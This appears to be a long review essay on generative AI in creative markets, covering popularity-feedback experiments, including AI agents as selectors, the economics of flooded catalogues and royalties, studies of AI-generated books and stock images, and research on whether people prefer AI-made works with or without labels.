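Listeners in the Music Lab chose from a fixed set of songs. In a real market, musicians and illustrators look at what is popular before they decide what to make next, so popularity signals can also affect which works get made. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included this step, with 1,008 people and black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels.

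Each of 128 separate markets began with one picture. Participants took turns looking at up to twelve of the latest pictures in their market, choosing one, changing between 1 and 24 of its pixels and adding the result. The researchers asked them to try to make something that later participants would choose. Each market closed after sixty turns. Half of the markets showed how often people had already chosen each picture, and each of these was paired with a market that began with the same picture but showed no counts.

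Showing people how popular each picture was made the pictures in a market more alike, whether the researchers compared their pixels, how closely they were related by descent, or what they seemed to depict according to a vision model. The starting picture also influenced the market for longer. People's choices were less evenly spread across the pictures, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.61 to 0.69.

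The researchers then estimated how people had been choosing. In markets with counts, a substantial share of choices fitted a rule of picking one of the most popular pictures, while almost none did in markets without them. These choices replaced ones that had looked random, and the share that depended on the pictures themselves stayed about the same. People seem to have used popularity mainly when they had no strong view. This is a milder effect than abandoning their own judgment, but it could still matter in a flooded market, where people have no strong view about many of the works.

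In markets with counts, people also altered the pictures more cautiously. They changed fewer pixels. When a separate group classified the edits, the odds that an edit turned the picture into something fundamentally different were 16 per cent lower, and the odds that it extended an existing pattern were 18 per cent higher. The counts may have caused this caution directly, or something about the popular pictures may have led people to make smaller changes. The researchers say it would take another experiment to tell which.

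Another 486 people rated the pictures. For about the first 48 turns, pictures from markets with counts scored lower for aesthetics and creativity than pictures from markets without them. In the last twelve turns the gap shrank and may have reversed, with pictures from markets with counts scoring slightly higher. The evidence for a reversal is weak. For both aesthetics and general appeal, p = 0.14, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in seven if the counts had no effect at that stage.

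The researchers offer a possible explanation for the reversal, if it is real. They model a picture as a string of ones and zeros whose quality is the number of ones. Random changes usually improve a poor string, which is mostly zeros, so bold editing helps. The same editing usually spoils a good string, which is mostly ones. Cautious copying of popular works would then slow improvement early on and protect good work later.

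Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI-generated pictures of imaginary hybrid animals. More than 10,000 people used their website in 2020, and the experiment assigned them to sixteen worlds. Visible votes again made success more unequal and less predictable, but they also led some worlds to develop their own trends, and the results were more diverse. One plausible reason this differs from Gautheron's finding is that Epstein's participants voted on animals that mostly came from the generator, whereas Gautheron's had to build on whatever they chose, so each popular picture led to similar ones.

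### AI agents as selectors

Models increasingly select works as well as make them. Language models rank candidates for recommendation systems, and the song generator LeVo 2 was trained partly on songs chosen by an automatic score. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, could also compile a playlist or a reading list. It may see the same counts and charts that people see, and its choices may be added to them.

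*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment to test how AI agents respond to popularity signals. The works were all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. A thousand agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, read the titles and abstracts and chose any number of papers to read in full. They worked one after another in ten communities of 100. In five of the communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had chosen each paper.

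Agents who saw the counts chose fewer papers, 14.3 on average instead of 17.3. Their choices were also more concentrated. About 13 papers received 80 per cent of the choices in the communities with counts, compared with about 23 in those without. The average Gini coefficient was 0.844 with counts and 0.753 without, and all five communities with counts were more unequal than any of the five without. The overall ranking of the papers hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two conditions, so the counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already shared.

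A second experiment tested the effect of luck directly. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and ran twenty new communities of ten agents, in pairs. In one community of each pair, a random ten papers started with five fake selections, and in the other, the remaining ten did. Agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had this head start and 14.45 per cent of the time when it didn't. The advantage was as large for the last five agents as for the first five.

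Five fake selections had a large effect, but the experiment's design favoured it. Every paper without a head start began at zero, so the first agent in each community saw ten papers with five selections and 104 with none. The difference of about 46 percentage points may also combine gains for the boosted papers with losses for their rivals. Five more selections would not help a paper that already had thousands of readers in the same way. The experiment is much closer to the situation of a newly uploaded work in a catalogue full of unplayed ones.

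Hashemi and colleagues stayed closer to the original Music Lab and used many more agents, 168,480 of them, running on thirteen different models. Each agent picked four titles from 48 new songs made with Suno, read the lyrics without hearing the music, and decided which songs to recommend. With songs in random order, the counts pulled recommendations away from the agents' independent choices about nine times as far, on average, as they had pulled people's downloads in 2004 and 2005. With a ranked list, they pulled them about four times as far. The study measured this distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. People's downloads had later moved back towards the independent ranking, but the agents' recommendations didn't reliably do so.

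More capable models followed the crowd less. With a ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with people is rough. Nobody has yet given people exactly the same task, and the Music Lab's visitors heard real recordings, chose how many to play and downloaded songs they could keep.

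Both experiments also used populations that don't resemble a human audience. People come to a list of songs with different histories, so some will love a song that the rest ignore, whereas copies of one model have the same training and largely the same preferences. In Chupilkin's first experiment, every agent chose the same paper, including the 500 that could not see the others' choices. Their choices could differ only because of the order of the list, the counts and the randomness in how the model generates an answer. A thousand such choices are therefore much weaker evidence of a paper's merit than the choices of a thousand independent readers, although a counter on a web page would look the same in both cases. Copies may also provide fewer of the dissenters who help a good work recover.

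Hashemi's team added some variety by giving each agent an invented person's age, background and favourite genres, but all the agents in each world ran on the same model. Neither experiment tested a mix of choices from several models and from people with different tastes, which a real service might receive. The single-model results would be more relevant if most agents came to rely on one or two models.

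### An experiment with a varying share of AI-generated works

None of these experiments varied the share of AI-generated works. The Music Lab used songs by human bands, and Gautheron's participants edited every picture by hand. All of Epstein's animals and all of Hashemi's songs came from generators, and Chupilkin used one fixed set of published papers. The experiments show that popularity signals can reward luck in many kinds of market, but they do not show whether this happens more when half of the works are AI-generated.

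Researchers could test the effect of AI-generated works by keeping the Music Lab's 48 songs per world and changing only how many are AI-generated, using either none, 12, 24 or 36. Holding the total at 48 would separate this effect from that of a larger catalogue. For each mixture, eight worlds of 700 people would see download counts and one world of 1,400 would not, as in the original experiment. The songs would appear in random order, so that position doesn't systematically favor any song, and without labels showing who or what made them. The four mixtures would need 28,000 people in total, about twice as many as the Music Lab. Repeating the experiment with a second random draw of songs would help check whether a few unusual songs drive the result, but would raise the total to 56,000 people.

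The worlds without counts would show how much people wanted the AI-generated songs without popularity signals. Comparing them with the worlds that had counts would show whether those signals helped or hurt human-made songs beyond the effect of that demand. The urn model suggests that if AI-generated songs are closer to one another in appeal than human-made songs are, early luck should matter more as their number grows, and the same song's success should vary more from world to world. If a few AI-generated songs are much more appealing than the rest, a song's success could vary less.

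## What does a much larger supply do to sales, quality and discovery?

A bigger catalogue can be good for audiences even if most of the additions are bad. Suppose a record label can afford to release only 100 of the 1,000 demos it receives. Because success is hard to predict, some of the 900 rejected songs would have been hits, and releasing everything would give listeners a chance to find them. If the label could tell which 100 were best, releasing the rest would only add worse songs. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel made this argument about digitisation, which let musicians release recordings without a label. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ask whether it also holds for books written with language models.

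The size of the gain depends on how quality varies. Suppose each work's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. If Φ(x) is the chance that one work falls below a level x, the chance that all N works do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. The expected quality of the best work is then

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

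where φ is the bell curve itself. The answer is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 works, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million. A hundred times as many works therefore improves the best one by about one standard deviation. Going from 10,000 works to 30,000 improves it by only about a quarter of one.

### Weaker works, similar works and works nobody finds

AI-generated works may be worse on average. If their average is one standard deviation below that of human works, with the same spread, the best of a million is about 3.9 standard deviations above the human average, no better than the best of 10,000 human works. The lower average has this large an effect because it makes an AI-generated work about a hundred times less likely than a human one to exceed that level. The best of a million is also about 3.9 if AI-generated works match the human average but have only 80 per cent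 of the human spread. Adding weak works to 10,000 human ones still can't make the best available work worse, provided the human works all stay available.

Works from one generator may also succeed or fail together. Suppose a shared factor, such as how well the generator handles voices, accounts for half of the variance in their quality. The expected best of a million works then falls to 4.9 × √0.5, or about 3.4, about the same as for 2,000 independent works. Similarity also limits who benefits, since a million smooth ballads are of little use to someone who wants rough folk songs.

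Real listeners differ from the theory mainly because they never hear a million songs. If someone tries 100 new songs a year at random, the best will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the catalogue's average, however large the catalogue is. If half of the catalogue becomes AI-generated songs that are one standard deviation worse, the best will be only about 2.3 above the original average. The listener can compensate by trying more songs, but that takes time, which economists call a search cost. A flood can therefore improve the best song in the catalogue while worsening the best song that a typical person finds. Which effect matters more depends on reviews, friends and recommendation software, because they let people search without sampling at random.

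### Does a flood make hits bigger?

The urn model in the previous section had a fixed set of songs. The economist Herbert Simon proposed a model in 1955 that lets new ones enter. Each new play goes to a song nobody has played before with probability *a*. Otherwise it goes to an old song, chosen in proportion to past plays. A song with *k* of the first *n* plays therefore gets the next one with probability

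$$(1-a)\,\frac{k}{n}$$

After $n$ plays in total, a song's own plays have grown roughly as $n^{1-a}$, so its share of all plays has shrunk as $n^{-a}$. If *a* is zero, the expected share stays constant, as in the urn. After a million plays, the first song has an expected share of about 26 per cent if *a* is 0.1, but only about 0.1 per cent if *a* is 0.5.

More new songs therefore mean smaller hits. The proportion of songs with exactly one play rises from 53 to 67 per cent between these two cases, yet the Gini coefficient among songs with at least one play falls from about 0.85 to 0.42 in the long run. Cumulative advantage still operates, but new songs keep drawing away some of the audience before any song can build up a dominant share. A flood of new songs need not increase concentration, even when everyone who plays an old song chooses it based on what others have played.

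But *a* measures plays, so uploads can multiply without changing it much if, as on Deezer, few people play the new songs. Recommendation software strongly influences *a*. If the software only recommends songs with a listening history, new songs rarely get a first play, and *a* falls as uploads increase.

The software can also favour popular songs more strongly than in Simon's model. Under proportional choice, a song with 60 plays is twice as likely to get the next play as a song with 30. If the software recommends songs in proportion to the square of their plays, the song with 60 is four times as likely to get it. Under a rule like that, one early leader eventually gets nearly all the plays that go to old songs. A service worried about spam has a reason to adopt both kinds of cautious rule, so its response to a flood could concentrate plays on fewer songs.

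### Shared royalties

Musicians can lose money to songs that none of their fans play. In the earlier example, a service has 100 million plays a month and $400,000 to share out, and a band with 2 million plays gets $8,000. Suppose AI-generated songs get 25 million plays and the band keeps its 2 million.

| Where the 25 million plays come from | All plays | Pool | Band's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
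| Existing subscribers listen for longer | 125 million | $400,000 | $6,400 |
| They replace plays of other musicians | 100 million | $400,000 | $8,000 |
| New subscribers bring in more money | 125 million | $500,000 | $8,000 |

Dilution in the strict sense happens only in the top row, where the band loses a fifth of its income but no plays. In the middle row, the other musicians lose a total of $100,000 because listeners have switched, and in the bottom row nobody loses money.

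The money involved is still small relative to the whole industry. Streaming services took in $20.4 billion from recorded music in 2024 and paid about 70 per cent of it to artists and labels, according to Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement. If non-fraudulent plays of AI-generated songs made up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of plays on every service, as estimated for Deezer, they would earn about $20 million to $65 million a year. The true figure could be higher, since Deezer keeps these songs out of its recommendations.

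Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams per track keeps some of this money from songs that hardly anyone plays. A more thorough change would be to divide each subscriber's money only among the songs that subscriber played. Suppose two people each contribute $7 to royalties. One leaves 90 AI-generated songs playing in the background, and the other plays ten folk songs. Under a shared pool, the folk musicians get a tenth of the $14, or $1.40. If each person's money is divided separately, they get $7. Separate division also prevents a bot account from generating more in royalties than its own subscription brought in.

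Lower pay could in turn lead people to create less, an effect called crowding out. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) suggests why this might not end in complete replacement. In its model, generators learn from human works, so their output loses value when people create less, and human work then becomes worthwhile again. The argument assumes that the generator's algorithm stays the same and that it needs new human works to stay useful.

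People who keep working may also put in less effort. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave professional illustrators AI assistance in an experiment described in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. Their pictures improved quickly at first, but further work then improved them much less than it would have without AI. Many illustrators chose to stop early, which saved time but left them with a worse final picture.

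### Books on Amazon

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran a detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books. It found AI text in almost no books from before 2023 and in more than 60 per cent of those released in 2025. The detector checked only the previews, so the rest of a flagged book may not be AI-generated.

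The researchers measured a book's quality by its number of reader ratings, projected to six years after release. On this measure, average quality fell after 2022. Books with AI text had 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had lower average star ratings, 4.22 against 4.46. Star ratings are a useful check because a good book that nobody finds would get no ratings and so count as a bad one.

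Reimers and Waldfogel found improvement below the top ranks, rather than at the top, where the best-of-N argument predicts it. In categories where releases grew faster, the top 200 books each month did not get more ratings. Below rank 600, the book at a given rank had about 12 per cent more ratings in a category with 10 per cent more releases. One possible explanation is that the extra books are weaker on average and rarely exceptional. Another is that reaching the top 200 takes an established audience or a marketing budget, which a language model doesn't provide.

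The researchers estimated the value to readers as consumer surplus, the benefit people get from books beyond the price they pay. They compared all new books with the same list after removing those with AI text. The additional books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers replace one book with another.

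These estimates have changed considerably between versions. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel put the possible long-run gain at a quarter to a half, but the latest abstract of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) describes the increase as modest. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, separates the effects of quantity and quality. If average quality had fallen and the number of books had stayed the same, consumer surplus would have dropped by 13 per cent, but with the larger number of books it rose by about 5 per cent.

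All these calculations require an assumption about what human authors would have written without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI crowded out human writing. Authors who had published before language models became common released more books starting in 2024, and their output of books without AI text stayed stable. Reimers and Waldfogel compared them with earlier authors at the same stage of their careers, because all current authors were exposed to language models.

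Much of the quality gap arises because newcomers and authors with little earlier success used AI more. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 35 to 40 per cent as large, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025. Evidence from 2023 may therefore understate how well later AI-assisted books compete.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion for human authors in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, and matched the novels to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20 per cent of titles and 11.3 per cent of revenue. Most of these books sold little, but the most successful earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

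Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half. The sample exaggerates both the growth in titles and this decline because it includes only books released since January 2023. It starts with the releases of one quarter and ends with those of thirteen, so the number of titles would have grown up to 13-fold even if authors had kept publishing at the same rate. Novels usually sell best when they are new, so revenue per title would also have fallen as the sample aged.

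A fairer comparison counts each book's sales from before its release until 90 days afterwards. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, revenue per selling title fell in six of eight genres. Among books without AI text, it fell in seven, so Chakrabarty and colleagues can rule out that poorly selling AI books merely pulled down the average. In the eighth, fantasy and horror, revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 per cent. AI text arrived latest in that genre and was least common there.

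That pattern is consistent with competition from AI but doesn't prove it. The comparison group is only one genre, and a fashion for fantasy novels could produce the same result. More human authors might also have entered the other genres. The evidence on subscriptions is more specific. Readers of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, can borrow books without paying for each one. In genres with many titles on the service, the sales lead of books without AI text over books with substantial AI text was about 8.5 percentage points smaller. Readers may be more willing to try an unknown author when they can borrow the book.

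Output can stay stable while revenue per book falls, because authors may keep writing even if they earn less, especially if writing was never their main income. Reimers and Waldfogel also covered every kind of e-book and counted ratings, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue in one part of the market, where readers want many books of a familiar type.

### Pictures, with better comparison groups

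A large stock-image marketplace, which sells pictures for adverts and articles, provides a cleaner test because it allowed AI images of only some subjects. In December 2022, it announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, but it did not allow AI images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search keyword as a market and compared 1,445 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. If uploads doubled for tennis balls and stayed level for Starbucks, they would attribute the doubling to the new policy.

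*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) provides the latest estimates. Production of new images rose by 136 per cent and total sales by 82 per cent. Production of images made without AI fell by 15 per cent, their sales by 28 per cent, and the number of artists making them by 29 per cent.

Total sales grew, but in Goldberg and Lam's theoretical model they could have fallen. Buyers in the model decide whether searching is worth the effort. More choice attracts them, but enough poor images would make searching so tiresome that they leave. In this marketplace, that effect did not outweigh the attraction of more choice. The marketplace checked submissions by hand for spam, required labels and let buyers filter out AI images, and a music service may lack these defences.

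The effect on variety is less clear. The 2025 version of the study found that AI images covered areas that earlier pictures had not and increased the spread of images within a market. The 2026 version emphasises that AI images cluster tightly, which may limit their value to buyers, while artists working without AI moved into niches. These findings are compatible, because a catalogue can gain new kinds of picture and still have too many similar pictures of each kind.

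The brand-name markets are a good but imperfect comparison group. If photographers who lost sales of tennis ball images started photographing Starbucks cups instead, uploads would rise in the comparison group and the estimated crowding out would be too large. The measure of sales is also approximate, because the researchers could see whether an image had ever sold but not how many times.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a smaller fall in human output on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga art. The image generator NovelAI launched in October 2022, and by November about 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated. The share among comics was 4 per cent, because a comic's characters must look the same in every panel. Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists, the comparison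 group, and those with links to a commercial page cut theirs by 14.3 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also found that illustrations received fewer bookmarks per post. Uploads fell most among illustrators who drew characters that AI users had copied heavily, which suggests competition played a part. The most exposed illustrators responded by avoiding tags that were common on AI images and drawing characters from more series, so each artist's work became more varied as their output fell.

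Artists may also react to a website's stance on AI. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) examines two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched its own image generator, while activity rose, at least for a while, on Graffiti Kingdom, which banned AI-generated art. Some of the decline on other websites could therefore be due to protest or discouragement, which would reduce human output even if nobody looked at the AI images.

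The studies measured different things, so an empty cell in the table means that the study gives no usable estimate.

| Market | Comparison | Total consumption | Human output | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon e-books, Reimers and Waldfogel | Same books with AI titles removed; earlier authors at the same career stage | – | Stable | – |
| Self-published novels, Chakrabarty and colleagues | 2023 and 2025 releases; genres with more and less AI | – | – | – |
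| Stock images, Goldberg | Brand-name markets closed to AI | Up 82% | Down 15% | Mixed |
| Pixiv, Kim and colleagues | Comic artists | – | Down 10.1% | Wider range of series among the most exposed illustrators |

Human output fell in both picture markets but not among established authors. This may be because readers follow authors they like, while a journalist who needs a photograph of a petrol pump doesn't care who took it. Pixiv's illustrators, who also have followers, cut back somewhat less than stock-image artists. Fans may protect musicians in the same way, in which case the makers of anonymous background music would be most at risk.

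## Do people prefer AI-made works when they choose?

Customers of the stock-image marketplace bought many AI-generated pictures even though sellers had to label them. Sales figures like these reflect both which works people like when they don't know who or what made them and how much knowing the maker changes their liking. Experiments can separate the two. Researchers measure the first by comparing AI-generated and human-made works without labels, and the second by showing people the same work with different labels.

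Suppose listeners rate unlabelled AI-generated songs half a point higher than human-made ones on a seven-point scale, and labelling a song "AI" lowers its rating by 0.8 points. With labels, the human-made songs lead by 0.3 points. If the label lowers the rating by only 0.2 points, the AI-generated songs still lead. Predicting what people will choose in a labelled market therefore requires measuring both how they rate unlabelled songs and how much the label changes those ratings.

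### Paying for games designed by people and by AI

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured both numbers in an experimental market for computer games. Their three studies used real payments and involved 1,025 people in the United States and more than 1,600 games.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris or Pong, and sent three rounds of instructions to a coding agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which rewrote the game. They tried each version before asking for more changes. For the AI-designed games, another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote one short paragraph of ideas, and the same coding agent turned it into a game. The AI could not test or improve its game.

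The human-designed games were therefore AI-assisted. The experiment compares human ideas with AI ideas, not handmade games with machine-made ones.

The designers then became customers. After trying a game, each stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least another minute instead of the plain version. The computer then drew a random price. Someone who offered 40 cents would pay 25 cents if that was the price, but would get the plain version for free if the price was 60 cents. The offer affects only whether customers buy, not how much they pay, so they gain nothing by naming a false figure.

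Customers offered $0.47 on average for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. If offers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-designed game would get a higher offer than a randomly chosen human-designed one about 59 per cent of the time.

Creative professionals came closer to matching the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 of them for the second study and had 549 new customers value their games in the third. These customers offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, which corresponds to the AI winning about 55 per cent of the time. Only 51 of the professionals worked in video games. The rest were graphic designers and content creators, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced game designers than "professional" might suggest.

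The AI also did well among the best games. The researchers found no group of outstanding human designers, although hundreds of different people might be expected to produce more varied games, and so more exceptional ones, than one model answering the same prompt. Customers rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished, possibly because the AI supplied more ideas. Its single message to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over three rounds and the amateurs 60.

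The designers didn't expect this result. Amateurs predicted that their own game would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals predicted 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

Disclosing who had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents when customers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling customers that the human designer would receive their money didn't help the human games either. Customers correctly recalled 92.8 per cent of the labels, so they had noticed them. Customers who saw no labels put the chance that a human had designed a game at an average of 59.3 per cent for the AI's games and 58.2 per cent for the human ones, so they had not worked out which were which.

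Customers could still have a small preference for human designers, worth a few cents, but the data rule out a large one. The test comparing the AI's lead with and without disclosure gave p = 0.79, which implies that disclosure could have reduced the lead by up to about 7 cents or increased it by up to about 5. One label described a person working with an AI and the other an AI working alone, so both mentioned AI. The study did not include a game that a person had coded by hand, and customers might pay more for one.

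### Songs people enjoy but don't replay or share

Labels had a clearer effect on music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, ran three studies with German-speaking participants. The first surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most had heard AI-generated music, and the majority had no objection to it. In the second, 425 people heard electronic dance music in 2024, and telling them that AI had generated it did not lower their ratings.

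The third study, with 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music, varied both who made the song and whether listeners were told. Listeners who weren't told said they were more likely to listen again to the AI-generated songs, but would pay about the same for both kinds. Telling listeners who made the song reduced both their desire to listen again and the amount they would pay. Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the pop listeners.

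In *AI composer bias* (2022), Shank and colleagues had also found that a label had no effect for electronic music. In the same research, listeners were more likely to think an AI had composed electronic music than classical music, so the label may have added little to what they already assumed. Pop listeners don't always penalise AI either. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of 64 students in Singapore who heard AI-generated pop songs under both labels. They reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when the songs were labelled "AI".

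People don't always support music they enjoy. *Liking Without Endorsing*, by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton, describes three experiments. People expected to enjoy AI-generated music less than human-made music, but the difference shrank once they heard it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of people preferred human-made music in principle. Within 60 seconds of listening, they rated an AI-generated song as highly as one labelled "human-made". Even so, they were 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse AI music, for example by replaying or sharing a song or exploring the artist.

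Poe's explanation is that people don't want others to see them liking AI music. That makes sense for sharing, but less so for replaying a song at home, which is private. The paper also describes a conflict between enjoying a song and already disliking AI creativity, which could reduce both sharing and replaying.

Small differences in sharing can greatly change the size of a song's audience. Suppose 100 people hear a song, and every 100 listeners bring in 90 more by sharing it. Those 90 bring in 81, and so on, until about 1,000 people have heard it. If listeners share 20 per cent less, the first 100 bring in only 72 and the total is about 360. This is only an illustration, because the Dayton experiments measured willingness to share, not how far songs spread. An AI label can also reduce the number of first listeners, because people who expect to dislike the song may never play it.

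Ratings of how much people like music may also not measure everything they get from it. Wu and Holmes (2026) asked listeners whether they imagined a story while instrumental music played. Their two studies had 399 participants, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. In the second, pieces labelled as AI compositions prompted fewer and less engaging stories than pieces labelled as human compositions, regardless of who or what had composed them. Kimaya Lecamwasam's research, summarised in the MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say*, found a difference in the music itself, with human-composed pieces better at evoking the intended emotion even when listeners said they preferred the AI's.

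### Ratings and side-by-side choices

Whether a study finds a preference can depend on how people are asked. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, had 250 people rate art on a scale and 102 people choose between two options. The choices showed that people liked and valued human-made art more, but the ratings did not reliably show this.

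Ratings and choices can conflict even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman likes a human-made painting at 5.2 on a seven-point scale and an AI-generated one at 5.0. If she can give only whole numbers, she rates both 5, but if she has to choose, she picks the human-made painting every time. Her ratings show no preference, while her choices make a tiny one look total. The paper *Original art paintings are chosen over their "color-rotated" versions* adds that a forced choice can produce a winner even when viewers are indifferent to both pictures or dislike both.

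Making people choose between two works doesn't inherently favour human art, though. In *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Van Hees and colleagues (2023) showed 127 people 50 pairs of pictures, each with one human-made work and one from DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. Participants didn't know which was which, and they chose the AI-generated picture more often, with an average preference 0.48 standard deviations above an even split. A separate group identified the computer-made picture more often than chance would predict, so people may have liked the AI pictures despite visible signs of their origin.

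The kind of judgment matters as well. Bellaiche and colleagues asked 149 people to rate 30 paintings, all AI-generated, with randomly assigned labels, in *Humans versus AI*. The human label raised ratings by the following amounts:

| Judgment | Advantage of a human label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 |
| Beauty | 0.22 |
| Profundity | 0.47 |
| Worth | 0.61 |

The label hardly changed how much people liked a painting, but it had a much larger effect on how much they thought the painting was worth. Someone who buys a poster to brighten a kitchen may therefore care less about the artist than a collector does. However, people were only giving their opinions of the paintings' worth and didn't have to pay for them.

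### Guessing who made a work

Most works that people come across carry no reliable label, so people form their own beliefs about whether a human or an AI made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied these beliefs using a test that 11,123 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten took in 2024. The readers judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median reader got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Afterwards, the readers were asked to name a favourite picture.

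Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture they had judged, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made it. Among everyone else, only 54.6 per cent thought so about the same pictures. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to people in general, people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about equally strong for AI-generated and human-made ones.

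It also held for people who disliked AI art. The table groups people by their opinion of AI art, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The third column includes only those whose favourite was AI-generated.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-generated | Believed a human made that favourite | Both, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
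| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% |

More than a third of the group most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite and thought a human had made it. They tended to choose AI pictures that other people also took for human work, and they were more likely than AI art's admirers to judge the same picture human. The hostile group still scored 63.9 per cent on the test overall, the best of the five groups.

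Two explanations fit these results. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may conclude that a human made it because they enjoy it. Relying on enjoyment would be a poor way to detect AI, as an earlier poetry experiment by Porter and Machery illustrates. Its 230 participants rated ten unlabelled poems before guessing who wrote them. They gave the AI-generated poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human ones 4.18, and for each extra point of liking they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human". They guessed correctly 47.3 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

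Asking for the rating first doesn't prove that liking caused the guess, since people may have formed a belief about the author while reading. Such beliefs can change the experience. In Ansani and colleagues' *AI performer bias* (2024), listeners liked music less when they thought an AI had performed it. When asked how two renditions differed, they made up differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics.

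How well people detect AI also depends on the medium and on how strictly the test is scored. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that listeners generally couldn't tell AI-generated songs from human-made ones. The Deezer survey's 97 per cent failure rate includes everyone who misjudged at least one of three songs, according to *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*.

### Why the results differ, and what labels can do

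Differences in how researchers picked the works could explain much of the disagreement. The blog's author had screened out AI pictures with obvious faults, such as malformed hands, from Chen's data, and the human works were well regarded. Conlon and Schwardmann instead used the AI's first attempt at each game. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten works is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, which is about five times the gap between the AI's games and the amateurs'. Comparing the best of ten works from one side with the first from the other can therefore easily reverse the result.

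An "AI" label applies both to carefully selected songs and to songs mass-produced by spammers. If most of the labelled songs people try are poor, they may learn to skip all labelled songs, including ones they would have liked.

The age of the generator matters mainly when people compare works without labels. People chose DALL·E 2's pictures over human ones in 2023, and Porter and Machery's AI-generated poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, so even old generators could make works that people preferred to human ones. A newer generator can make better works without changing how people feel about AI. People would then prefer unlabelled AI works by a wider margin, while an AI label would reduce that preference by the same amount as before, so labels would change people's choices less often. Older findings that people prefer human works may therefore become outdated sooner than findings about labels.

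How much an AI label puts people off can depend on the medium. Labels had no detectable effect in the studies of games and electronic dance music, but they did in Friedrichsen's study of pop songs. Edelblum and Poe found that listening closed the gap for music but reading did not close it for writing, so a music service's experience with labels is a poor guide for a bookshop. The effect can also depend on the audience. In *Who made the paintings*, only art experts liked paintings less when told that AI had made them.

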